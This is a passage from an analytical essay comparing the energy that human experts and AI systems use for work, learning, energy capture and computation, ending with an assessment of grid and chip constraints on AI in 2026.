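| Software development | 80% | 123 Wh | 3.67 | 73 Wh | 367 Wh |
| Legal | 60% | 171 Wh | 1.31 | 26 Wh | 131 Wh |
| Healthcare | 28% | 438 Wh | 3.04 | 61 Wh | 304 Wh |
| Office support | 38% | 440 Wh | 3.30 | 66 Wh | 330 Wh |

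The expert's brain used less energy than GLM 5.2 in all 13 types of work in the study. The expert's whole body used less in only four, which were sales and the last three rows of the table. The AI does best on long tasks that it usually gets right. The hours come from tasks on which the AI succeeded, and some rows are based on as few as five tasks, so one more success or failure could change the order.

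The same tasks tend to fail repeatedly, but dividing by the success rate assumes that any failed task will eventually succeed if retried. When Zeinali and colleagues ran every task twice, both attempts had the same outcome 78 percent of the time, compared with the 51 percent expected if the attempts were independent. Running every task four times quadrupled the energy but raised the value of the successful work by only 26 percent. For the hardest tasks, the true energy per success is much higher than the figure in the table, or infinite if the task never succeeds.

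But the test is also strict, because two equally good experts would each match or beat the other only half the time, or somewhat more if they often tied. A model that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks may be doing better work than the expert, yet only the model's energy is divided by a success rate.

The choice of hardware can affect energy use as much as the choice between person and machine. Running another model, Qwen3.6-27B, on one H100 chip instead of eight cut its energy use by more than two-thirds, to 44 watt-hours per task, and produced work of nearly the same value. Eight chips finished only 22 percent sooner. The single-chip system delivered 87 percent of GLM 5.2's value with 37 percent of the energy GLM 5.2 used. If that proportion held for software development, a success would take about 52 watt-hours, less than the expert's brain uses.

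The AI compares less favorably with experts who also use AI. These experts took about 23 percent less time than experts without AI, and GLM 5.2 matched their work about half as often. If its success rate on software tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, its energy use per success would double to about 250 watt-hours. The expert's body would use about 280 watt-hours, plus the electricity used by the expert's AI assistant.

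### One software task, boundary by boundary

The result changes for the software tasks, which take the expert 3.67 hours. GLM 5.2 uses 0.355 megajoules (99 watt-hours) per attempt, or 123 watt-hours per success. This rises to 185 watt-hours if the data centre draws a total of 1.5 watts for every watt of computing, the top of Sharma's range. If a person spends half an hour checking each attempt, including the failures, that adds about 38 minutes of human time per success. The table uses these figures and leaves out training and education.

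| What counts for the person | Person does the task | AI does it, unchecked | AI does it, person checks | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra brain energy from concentrating (1 W) | 4 Wh | 185 Wh | 186 Wh | Person |
| Whole brain (20 W) | 73 Wh | 185 Wh | 198 Wh | Person |
| Body during working hours (100 W) | 367 Wh | 185 Wh | 248 Wh | AI |
| Body all week (420 W) | 1,540 Wh | 185 Wh | 448 Wh | AI |
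| All energy an American adult uses (28,000 W) | 103,000 Wh | 185 Wh | 17,700 Wh | AI |

The expert and the AI use the same amount of energy if the expert draws about 50 watts, or 60 if someone checks the AI's work. The expert therefore uses less than the AI if only the brain is counted, but more if the whole body is. Zeinali and colleagues take 30 watts as typical for a laptop in active use, which adds 110 watt-hours to the expert's total. The brain and laptop together then use 184 watt-hours, almost exactly as much as the AI. With the 4-watt laptop that Cheung and colleagues assumed, they use 88.

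Having a person check the AI's work hardly changes the energy ratio at the narrow boundaries but changes it greatly at the widest one. There, the American expert uses more than 500 times as much energy as the AI if nobody checks its work, but only about six times as much if somebody does, because energy use at that boundary depends almost entirely on how many human hours the task takes. The preprint's very large ratios therefore apply only to work that AI does without human help.

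Including the energy used to make the chips could still change the third row. It would have to add about 120 watt-hours per task, more than the metered energy of one attempt, for the checked AI to use as much energy as the expert's body.

These figures also bear on the rival claim that energy use will hold AI back. GLM 5.2 spends about 25 minutes on each software task, so its share of the machine draws about 235 watts while it works. That is 12 times the power of a brain, but the model finishes almost nine times as fast. The gap in energy per task is therefore small compared with the gap of hundreds or thousands of times that the strongest versions of that claim require.

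### The energy used in learning

People and AI models both need energy to learn. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," Altman said at a summit in India in February 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He cited 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He objected that critics compare the energy needed to train a model with the energy a person needs to answer one question. He argued that the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question, and he thought AI had probably caught up on that measure.

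Altman is right that the usual comparison counts energy differently for AI and for people. His own comparison holds for questions that would take a person more than about a minute, if we count only the brain's energy and the answers are equally good. But his figure of 0.34 watt-hours is for an average query rather than an agent's work, and he published it before OpenAI released GPT-5.

Critics objected more to the attitude behind the remark than to its arithmetic. A columnist in The Irish Times (2026) called the argument fairly banal in one sense, as a defence of the energy that a valuable technology needs, but was more troubled by the framing because of how Altman and people like him seem to regard other human beings. Describing childhood as training treats a person as equipment for answering questions, when most of what happens in 20 years of life has value apart from any later work. This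 objection bears on whether to count the energy a child uses as part of the energy needed for their later job, though it doesn't change the number of joules.

The argument for counting the energy used in human evolution is weaker. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a comparison that counts this energy for humans has to count it for the models too.

A human body running at 100 watts for 20 years would use 17.5 megawatt-hours, which is slightly too high for an upbringing because small children use less. Training GPT-4 used 50 gigawatt-hours, by the estimate that Cheung and colleagues used, or about as much as 2,850 upbringings. Developers seldom publish figures for newer models. A training run that drew 200 megawatts for 100 days, a plausible size for a leading model in 2026, would use 480 gigawatt-hours, or about 27,000 upbringings. Smaller models use much less. Olin-Ammentorp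 calculates that training a model with 10 billion parameters uses about as much energy as 25 years of human life.

The comparison changes when we divide training energy among all the prompts a model answers, because one trained model can serve everybody. If a single model answered 2.5 billion prompts a day for a year, each prompt's share of a 50-gigawatt-hour training run would be 0.055 watt-hours. Its share of the 480-gigawatt-hour run would be 0.53 watt-hours, more than the energy used to answer a short prompt. Replacing the model after six months would double the training energy per prompt, and it would be far higher if few people used the model.

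Agent tasks use more computing than short prompts, so it is fairer to assign training energy in proportion to the computing each task uses. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of AI electricity in 2024 went to uses other than inference. If all of that went to training and other development, it would add 43 to 67 percent to the energy of each task. The software task would rise from 185 watt-hours to between 265 and 310.

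The energy used to raise a person has to be spread over one career. Forty years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 working hours, so 17.5 megawatt-hours adds 219 watt-hours to each. This adds about 800 watt-hours to the software task, raising the expert's total from 367 to about 1,170. Including learning on both sides therefore widens the AI's lead when the whole body is counted. If only the brain is counted, the expert's total with learning is about 235 watt-hours, still slightly less than the AI's.

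These totals don't show an important advantage people have in learning. A person can pick up a new procedure in an afternoon and use it immediately. Olin-Ammentorp notes that the brain updates only the regions involved in an experience, while standard training adjusts all of a language model's internal numbers. Jobs that keep changing favour a mind that can learn with little energy. A model that takes a lot of energy to train but little to copy is better suited to a job that millions of customers need done in the same way.

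### Bits per joule

Words, prompts and tasks depend on what people happen to want done. Takahashi and Hayashi propose more general measures of a system's efficiency, one for learning and one for control.

Learning efficiency is the amount of new information that a system stores about its surroundings, divided by the energy it uses. Suppose a robot has to find out which of 1,024 equally likely layouts a maze has. Once it knows, it has learned 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself 10 times. If it used 5 joules, its efficiency was 2 bits per joule. In general,

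learning efficiency = I(W_after ; Z | W_before) / E

Here Z is the fact to be learned, W is the internal state of the system before or after learning, and E is the energy used. I(…) is the number of bits the new state carries about Z beyond what the old state carried.

Control efficiency is based on empowerment, which measures how many different outcomes a system can reliably bring about. A robot arm that can move to any of eight distinguishable positions has 3 bits of empowerment. If an average move takes 6 joules, the arm's control efficiency is 0.5 bits per joule. The two measures can rank systems differently, since a camera with a good model of a room may be unable to change anything in it.

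For a system that reuses its memory, Landauer's bound limits the bits learned per joule of heat just as it limits the bits erased, but real systems fall far below that limit. Outside invented mazes, nobody can list every fact a system might learn, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how well a model compresses text instead. In their example, a model with 410 million parameters needs 3.44 bits to encode each token of a test, while one with a billion needs 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 450 million bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, which works out to about 0.1 bits saved per extra joule.

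That number depends heavily on the size of the test. With ten billion tokens instead of one billion, the same two models would score 1 bit per joule. The measure can rank models that take the same test, but comparing a model with a person would require both to take it, with energy measured within the same boundary. Takahashi and Hayashi also recommend separating the energy a system uses by being switched on from the energy a particular action adds, and the same distinction matters for people.

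### Whether a person's upkeep should count

When a person hands a task to AI, their body saves only the extra energy of concentrating. If concentrating adds 5 percent to the brain's power use, that is about 4 watt-hours for the software task. A firm asking whether giving today's work to AI will reduce the world's energy use should leave out the rest of the energy the person's body uses, because it doesn't change. By this count, the AI uses nearly 50 times as much energy as the expert's extra thinking, so delegating the task increases total energy use unless it also saves more energy elsewhere, such as by eliminating a commute or the need to heat an office.

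Upkeep counts when the number of minds can change. To add a million programmers, an economy has to raise and feed a million people or power a million more copies of a model. The strong claim is about this kind of long-run competition, so a test of it should count all the energy a person's body uses, including outside working hours, because a brain needs a body and rest to work. By the same reasoning, the total for AI should include the energy used for idle chips and for models that nobody ends up using.

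Holidays, cars and most other purchases are different, because people do not need them in order to think, and they are much of what people work for. Counting their energy as part of the work makes a richer programmer look less efficient than a poorer one who writes the same code.

If we count the energy used by a person's whole body, the first half of premise 2 is already true for much of the work that Zeinali and colleagues tested. The exceptions are tasks that a person finishes quickly or that the AI usually gets wrong. All the tested tasks end in a file, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a program. Nurses and electricians also have to move around, so computing is only part of the energy their work requires.

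## Capturing, storing and spending energy outside computation

A mind also needs energy to build, maintain and move the body or machine it runs on, and it must capture and store that energy. Machines now capture sunlight better than plants do, turn stored energy into movement with less waste, and use little or no power when idle. Living things store more energy per kilogram than batteries, and they build and repair themselves from common materials. Most of these advantages reflect what evolution and engineers have produced so far rather than physical limits.

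### Turning sunlight into food or electricity

Plants capture energy by photosynthesis, using sunlight to make sugar from carbon dioxide and water. Crops typically store no more than 1 percent of a year's sunlight, according to *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011). Commercial silicon panels turn just under 25 percent of the light that hits them into electricity, up from about 17 percent ten years ago, according to the *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026).

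The two percentages measure different things, because the crop's counts only the energy stored after the plant has used some to grow. For a fairer comparison, Blankenship and colleagues combined solar panels with equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, a storable fuel. With the 18 percent panels of 2011, this combination converted 10 to 14 percent of the energy in sunlight to hydrogen. The same calculation with a 25 percent panel gives up to 19 percent. Subtracting the energy used to make the panel changes little, because a panel generates that much energy in about one year and lasts about 20.

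Part of this lead comes from physical limits on photosynthesis as plants now perform it. Their pigments use only visible light, which carries about half of the sun's energy. Their two light-absorbing systems also compete for the same colours, which nearly halves efficiency compared with a design in which each used its own part of the spectrum. Blankenship and colleagues put the theoretical maximum efficiency at about 12 percent, which falls to 4.6 or 6 percent after known losses, depending on the type of plant. During rapid growth, plants reach more than 70 percent of those lower limits. They do much worse over a whole year, partly because they don't grow year-round.

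A solar cell with one light-absorbing material can convert at most about 32 percent of sunlight into electricity. Engineers can exceed that ceiling by stacking materials that absorb different colours, and Compound Semiconductor's *World's most efficient solar module* describes one such module that reached 34.4 percent. Genetic engineers could also change which colours plants absorb, so the lower ceiling for today's plants doesn't apply to every possible living thing.

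The difference in land use is larger than these percentages suggest, because people eat only part of a crop. A 100-watt body needs about 754,000 kilocalories a year. The table's crop figures are this number divided by average crop yields from *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021). The solar figures come from *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022), which measured 736 American solar farms on satellite images.

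| Source | Yield per square metre per year | Land for a steady 100 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1,390 kcal | 540 m² |
| Maize | 2,640 kcal | 290 m² |
| Sugar beet | 4,520 kcal | 170 m² |
| Solar farm, panels that follow the sun | 97 kWh | 9 m² |
| Solar farm, fixed panels | 110 kWh | 8 m² |

The solar figures include the gaps between rows of panels but not the unused land around them. In one Nevada project, the arrays took up 69 percent of the site. With unused land in that proportion, and a data centre that draws 1.5 watts for every watt of computing, 100 watts of computing would need about 20 square metres rather than 9. Losses in storing electricity for the night would add a little more. A person who ate only maize would still need about 14 times as much land, and one who ate only wheat about 27 times.

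Better energy capture can benefit people as well as artificial minds, because people can use solar panels to make food. Leger and colleagues analysed a system in which solar electricity makes hydrogen or another simple fuel, bacteria grow on it, and a factory extracts their protein. At best, about 0.4 percent of the sunlight ends up in food for people. At the average strength of sunlight on the Earth's surface, 170 watts per square metre, producing 100 watts of this food would take about 150 square metres, roughly half as much land as maize. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the factories, and nobody could live on protein alone.

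### Stored energy and movement

Body fat holds about 9 kilocalories per gram, or 10.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. That is about 37 times the 0.28 kilowatt-hours per kilogram that Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, reports for an experimental lithium-ion battery cell. Ten kilograms of fat could power a 100-watt body for six weeks, while the same weight of those cells would run a 100-watt computer for 28 hours, or one of Nvidia's H100 chips at full power for four hours.

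Fat has this advantage because it burns with oxygen from the air, whereas a lithium-ion battery has to carry all its reactants. That is a chemical limit on such batteries, but machines can burn fuel too. Diesel holds about 12 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, slightly more than fat. Weight also matters much less for a data centre than for a walking robot.

Electric motors waste less energy than muscles. Muscle working near its peak efficiency turns about 40 percent of the energy in ATP, the cell's fuel, into work, according to a figure Yanagida and colleagues cite. Making ATP from food loses more energy, so only about a quarter of the food energy a cyclist uses while riding becomes work. A good electric motor turns about 90 percent of its electricity into motion. A kilogram of fat stores 37 times as much energy as a kilogram of battery, but after these losses it provides only about ten times as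 much work.

Machines can turn sunlight into movement far more efficiently than people can. A square metre of maize supplies an average of 0.35 watts of food, which a cyclist turns into about 0.09 watts of work. A square metre of solar farm supplies 11 watts of electricity, or about 9 watts of movement if the battery and the motor each lose a tenth. That is about 100 times the cyclist's output, without counting the food the cyclist needs when not cycling. A robot that walks inefficiently could still lose much of this advantage.

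Yanagida and colleagues try to explain how muscle reaches 40 percent efficiency. They tracked single molecules of myosin, the protein that makes muscles contract, and saw them jitter back and forth until one happened to drift forward and lock into place. They propose that myosin relies on an unusually strong random jolt of about 8 kT, which is 40 percent of the 20 kT in one ATP molecule. Such a jolt should come about once in 3,000 tries. At 100 microseconds per try, that is one every 0.3 seconds, which matches the time myosin takes to use one ATP molecule. The timing match is interesting, but the calculation assumes the 40 percent efficiency and so cannot explain it. Muscle is not a heat engine, and no known law of physics limits its efficiency to 40 percent.

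### Power used while waiting

The brain uses 20 watts, which hard thinking barely changes, and it can't be switched off between tasks. Chips use much less power when idle than when busy. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, gives 59 watts for an idle H100, about three times the brain's power. The H100 draws up to 700 watts when working. For the B200, a newer chip that draws up to 1,000 watts, the study gives an idle figure of 140. Manufacturers rarely publish idle figures, and the one for the B200 comes from a single reported reading.

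Suppose a chip and a person each work 40 hours a week:

| | Energy while working | Energy during the other 128 hours | Increase due to those hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, left idle | 28 kWh | 7.6 kWh | 27% |
| B200, left idle | 40 kWh | 17.9 kWh | 45% |
| Either chip, switched off | 28 or 40 kWh | 0 | 0% |
| Human body at 100 watts | 4 kWh | 12.8 kWh | 320% |

The body still uses the least energy in total, but it uses most of that energy while the person is not working. The owner of an expensive chip would usually rather sell its spare hours to other customers than switch it off, but a person cannot share a brain this way.

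A computer can be off for years without losing a model's weights, because its permanent storage keeps them without power. A brain begins to die within minutes without oxygen. But seeds and frozen human embryos survive for years with almost no chemical activity, so physics does not rule out suspending a living mind. Nobody has ever stopped and revived a whole person in this way.

### The energy needed to make a chip

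Manufacturers usually publish the carbon emissions from making an AI chip, not the energy used. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for a board with eight H100s, or 164 kilograms per chip. The figure covers mining through final assembly, and memory accounts for 42 percent of it. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates 225 kilograms per chip, mainly because it attributes more emissions to memory.

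If all those emissions came from electricity at 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, making an H100 would take roughly 330 to 450 kilowatt-hours. If they all came from burning natural gas, at about 0.2 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of heat, it would take roughly 820 to 1,130. These figures may be somewhat high because some of the emissions come from industrial gases instead of energy use. An H100 running at 700 watts for five years uses about 30,700 kilowatt-hours, so making it takes roughly 1 to 4 percent as much energy as running it.

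Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *More than Carbon* using a different method. They took apart an A100, the H100's predecessor, and analysed what it contained. When they applied their results to the training of GPT-4, running the chips accounted for about 96 percent of the fossil fuel use. Running the chips also caused most of the damage in nine of the other 15 categories they assessed, while manufacturing caused most of it in the remaining six, including 71 percent of the depletion of minerals and metals.

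The surrounding equipment takes more energy to make than the chip does. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers a French supercomputer with 1,456 H100s. Making its computers, storage, power supply and cooling system released 2,169 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 1,500 kilograms per chip. Spread over the study's expected lifetimes for these parts, which range from 9 to 25 years, this comes to about 120 kilograms per chip per year, or 240 to 600 kilowatt-hours by the same conversion. That is 4 to 10 percent of what an H100 uses in a year at full power.

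If the chips averaged a third of full power, the share would rise to between 12 and 30 percent. In the software task from the previous section, a 30 percent share would add about 56 watt-hours, less than half the increase needed to bring the AI's energy use up to that of the expert's whole body.

Newer chips take more energy and materials to make, but they also do more work. Morand and colleagues estimate that the emissions from making one of Nvidia's professional graphics cards rose from about 50 kilograms in 2013 to about 200 for recent models. Emissions per unit of computing are falling. Nvidia reports 0.66 grams per 10^18 operations for the H100 board and 0.50 for the newer B200.

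### How cells build and repair themselves

Cells build proteins with much less energy than factories use to make chips. A ribosome joins small molecules called amino acids in the order that a gene specifies. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, compared the energy this uses with a general form of Landauer's bound:

1. Proteins contain 20 kinds of amino acid. Selecting the right one from an even mixture reduces 20 possibilities to one, which takes at least kT ln 20, or 1.24 × 10^-20 joules.
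2. The cell uses four ATP molecules to add each amino acid, or 3.17 × 10^-19 joules.
3. The cell therefore uses about 26 times the minimum, a little more than one order of magnitude above it.

Selecting one of 20 amino acids takes 4.3 bits, so the energy per amino acid is about 110 times the bound for a single bit. This is probably why Wolpert gave a figure of about 100 for the ribosome. Copying DNA is less efficient, using 165 times its minimum energy.

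The estimate that the ribosome uses 26 times the minimum energy ignores the entropy lost when free-floating amino acids line up in a chain. Kempes and colleagues partly accounted for this by treating every amino acid as distinguishable from every other. That raises the minimum by a factor of 1.6, so the ribosome uses about 16 times the minimum. Both figures describe building proteins, not thinking. For synapses, Kempes and colleagues cite estimates of 100,000 to 100 million times Landauer's bound.

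An average protein takes about 10^-16 joules to assemble. Making the 640 gigabytes of memory on NVIDIA's eight-chip board produces 546 kilograms of emissions. At 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, each bit takes almost a thousandth of a joule to make, enough to assemble nearly eight trillion proteins. A synapse needs many proteins, but assembling a million would take only 10^-10 joules.

However, proteins wear out, and cells must keep replacing them. In the smallest bacteria, most protein-making goes into repair, which raises the energy used for each lasting protein more than tenfold. Kempes and colleagues found that this overhead is negligible in larger cells, including those of mammals. But their measure is for cells that grow and divide. Most adult nerve cells never divide, so nearly all the proteins they make are replacements.

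Cells build and repair their parts at body temperature, using materials from ordinary food. Chip factories need purified silicon, special gases and much higher temperatures, and when a chip fails, its owner usually replaces it. An artificial mind can survive the failure because its owner can copy it to new hardware, but a person whose brain wears out can't be copied to a new one.

Raising a person for twenty years takes up to 17,500 kilowatt-hours, mostly to keep the growing body alive, even though building each protein takes little energy. Making an H100 and its full share of the French supercomputer's equipment would take about 3,000 to 7,500 kilowatt-hours, although one chip is not necessarily equivalent to one worker.

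No known law of physics prevents machines from growing and repairing themselves. Cells show that molecular machinery can do both using common materials and little energy, and engineers could in principle build something similar. Kempes and colleagues calculate that even a perfect protein-builder would need about a twenty-sixth as much energy as the ribosome, which limits how far such machinery could improve on biology.

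## Whether energy supply limits AI on Earth

Stiefel and Coggan make the most detailed case that a shortage of energy will stop or limit artificial minds. They calculate that an artificial superintelligence built with today's kind of chip would need about 800 times, and perhaps six trillion times, the generating capacity of the United States.

### The energy needed to simulate a brain

Their estimate comes from one equation:

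E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power one human brain uses, 12 watts. The factor f is the ratio of a computer's power use to a brain's for the same thinking. G is the number of human brains the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. The value of s is set at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

They take f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in cellular detail:

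1. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons of the cortex.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
3. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that the brain is 9 × 10^8 times as efficient as the computer.
4. But each simulated second took more than eight hours, about 30,000 times as long as in a living brain. Keeping up with the brain would take 30,000 times the power, so f is 2.7 × 10^13.

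Step 3 contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the paper's number, so f should be about 6.8 × 10^12. The table shows how much this matters. It also includes the paper's concession that a machine might copy what neurons do without every biological detail, and so use a thousandth of the energy.

| Machine three times as capable as | f as published | f from their own inputs | The same, with the thousandfold saving |
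|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 2.4 × 10^14 W | 2.4 × 10^11 W |
| Eight billion people | 7.8 × 10^24 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W | 1.9 × 10^21 W |

Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and even the one-person machine would need 12 times that after correcting the slip. The thousandfold saving matters more because it would cut that machine's power needs to a fifth of American generating capacity, which Stiefel and Coggan put at 1.2 × 10^12 watts. They reply that such a saving would reduce the problem without solving it, because they think a superintelligence has to outdo the whole human population.

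That requirement is open to question. They justify it by saying that people achieve most in groups, but they also accept that ten people working together do not produce exactly ten times as much as one. Many of the eight billion people also do the same kinds of work. But even with the thousandfold saving, a machine that had to match only a hundred people would need more power than humanity uses, so the argument depends on f.

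### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

Using a brain simulation to set f assumes that a machine must do as much computation as a brain to equal human intelligence. Stiefel and Coggan make this assumption explicitly. They agree that a machine need not reproduce the brain's structure, but maintain that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They point out that single neurons can perform complex calculations, and that the simple units in artificial neural networks leave out most of that computation.

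But the energy needed to simulate a brain is a poor guide to the energy needed to do a brain's job, because a simulation has to compute many things that simply happen in a brain, such as the flow of charged particles through a membrane. Similarly, adding two numbers by simulating an abacus molecule by molecule would take an enormous computer, but a pocket calculator can do the same sum with a tiny battery.

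The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar argument earlier, estimating that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need over 10 trillion watts. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg replied that such estimates can produce any energy figure, depending on how many operations per second they assume for the brain. Even for a single neuron, a detailed model takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond, while a simpler one that often produces the right firing pattern takes 13.

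Sandberg also gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which might take a person an hour. An ordinary laptop can sort the list in well under a second. With Stiefel and Coggan's inputs, simulating the person's brain for that hour would use about 78 terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours), a sixth of the electricity used by the world's data centres in 2025.

Research mathematics is a harder test than sorting, which computers do well and people do badly. A famous prize problem is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved it in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof that a smooth outside force can cause such a breakdown. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing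 of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents had to turn the method into a complete proof.

If each of the 10,000 agents kept a one-kilowatt chip fully busy, together they would have needed roughly 25 megawatts, or 2.2 gigawatt-hours over 88 hours. This includes Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 for the servers, networking and cooling around each chip. If each agent instead occupied a machine with eight such chips, the total would be 200 megawatts. Stiefel and Coggan's lowest published figure, for a machine that outdoes one person, is nearly five million times higher.

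They already say that success in limited domains, such as navigating mazes or writing text, does not show human-level intelligence. They require a machine to match the highest human abilities, including acting independently and adapting to new circumstances. This argument is partly persuasive, because a proof can be checked automatically, which gives an AI much clearer feedback than most work does, and no AI system yet does everything a person can. Their example of a task beyond the AI of 2023 was building a footpath, which requires planning a route and handling tools and materials.

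However, handling a wide range of tasks has taken far less energy than Stiefel and Coggan's premise implies. In the tests by Zeinali and colleagues, one model attempted tasks from 44 occupations and succeeded on 58 percent of the tasks, drawing about 235 watts while it worked on software. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which collects energy data for governments, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, but that is far below a factor of 10^12 or 10^13. Stiefel and Coggan would be right only if the abilities AI still lacks needed millions of times more energy than those it already has.

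They suggest that machines built from organic molecules might still achieve superintelligence. Their equation is more useful for estimating what it would take to simulate human brains in cellular detail on the hardware of the time. It gives no useful limit for AI that reaches the same results by other methods.

### When energy is the binding constraint

Energy can still hold AI back without making it impossible. Whether it does depends on what else is scarce, because a constraint binds only if relaxing it alone would raise output. Suppose a company owns chips that need 1,000 megawatts at full power but has a grid connection for only 600:

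| Change | Power the chips can use |
|---|---|
| None | 600 MW |
| The company buys 20% more chips | 600 MW |
| The price of electricity halves | 600 MW |
| The country doubles its power stations, with no new connection | 600 MW |
| The grid operator enlarges the connection by 20% | 720 MW |

An AI company can be short of power even if the country has plenty of electricity. In that case, it needs a larger grid connection and permission to use it.

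The price of electricity, as distinct from its supply, is a small part of the cost of AI. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $35 billion to build and equip, lasts five years and uses electricity priced at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The building and hardware cost $7 billion a year, and the electricity costs about $0.9 billion, or 11 percent of the total. With free electricity, the same budget would buy only about 13 percent more computing, and doubling the electricity price would raise the cost of computing by 11 percent.

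The same seems true globally. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, all the electricity data centres used in 2025 would cost about $49 billion. The IEA reports that capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion that year and expects it to grow another 75 percent in 2026.

Companies will pay a great deal to get electricity sooner because it is cheap compared with the chips. If the finished one-gigawatt data centre went without power for a year, its owner would waste $7 billion of hardware life. Paying three times the normal price for electricity would add only $1.8 billion. So companies build their own gas-fired power stations when the grid cannot connect them quickly. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how Elon Musk's xAI opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

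### Electricity supply and demand in 2026

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. The IEA estimates that they consumed 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and expects them to consume 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* puts the world's total consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025. The IEA gives data centres' share as 1.5 percent, although its totals imply 1.7 percent, and expects it to reach about 3 percent by 2030.

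The supply is also growing. The IEA expects world consumption to reach 30,700 TWh in 2027, an increase of 2,100 TWh in two years. That increase is more than four times the extra electricity it expects data centres to need over the five years to 2030.

AI's electricity use is growing much faster than overall electricity demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand from all data centres grew by 17 percent in 2025, compared with 3 percent for electricity as a whole. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI servers used 95 TWh in 2025 and will use 175 TWh in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

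Epoch AI reaches a higher figure by counting chips. Running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Gartner's 95 TWh is equivalent to an average of 11 gigawatts over the year. Most of the difference probably comes from what they measure. Gartner counts the electricity that servers drew during the year, while Epoch treats every chip sold by the end of the year as running at full power and includes cooling and networking.

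#### Grid connections, chips and capital

The most recent evidence suggests that power grids, not chips, are the main bottleneck. Morales (2026) draws this conclusion in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which reports on an IEA study from November 2026. Gartner also holds that available power now constrains AI capacity. The IEA study counts 93 large AI data centres with a combined projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Running them all at full power would use about 440 TWh a year, only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, but each centre needs a very large supply in one place.

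The strain already affects prices in some regions. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern United States rose 76 percent in the year to early 2026. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some industry observers blame poor forecasts by the regional grid operator more than the new demand. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres.

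Part of the problem is that grids must meet demand at the busiest hours. They have spare capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could free up 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent at peak times, which is equivalent to switching off for about 22 hours a year. That such a small cut could free so much capacity suggests that data centres are limited by supply at peak times rather than by total energy. Operators have not found these cuts easy, partly because training a model needs steady power for long periods.

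On-site generation avoids the queue for a grid connection but has its own bottlenecks. The IEA found that a data centre relying on its own gas plant has to install 30 to 70 percent extra capacity to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030.

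Chips and money are scarce too. In April 2026 the IEA reported a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. It also noted that data centres now cost more than technology companies can fund from their own resources, so construction depends on investors continuing to expect good returns. A fall in AI shares could slow construction as much as a shortage of electrical transformers.

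The binding constraint therefore differs from place to place. Across the industry, power and chip supply probably limit AI to a similar degree, because companies order chips to arrive when they expect to have power for them. A count of finished chips waiting for electricity would show which shortage is worse, but no one has made one. For now, chip supply and getting power to particular sites both appear to be leading constraints on AI in 2026, while the world's total energy supply does not.

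#### How long the growth can last

Forecasters have often revised their estimates of future demand. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need 194 gigawatts by 2035, up from its forecasts of 106 gigawatts seven months earlier and about 78 in April 2025. Announced projects are also a weak guide to what companies will finish. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's Stargate programme should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026.

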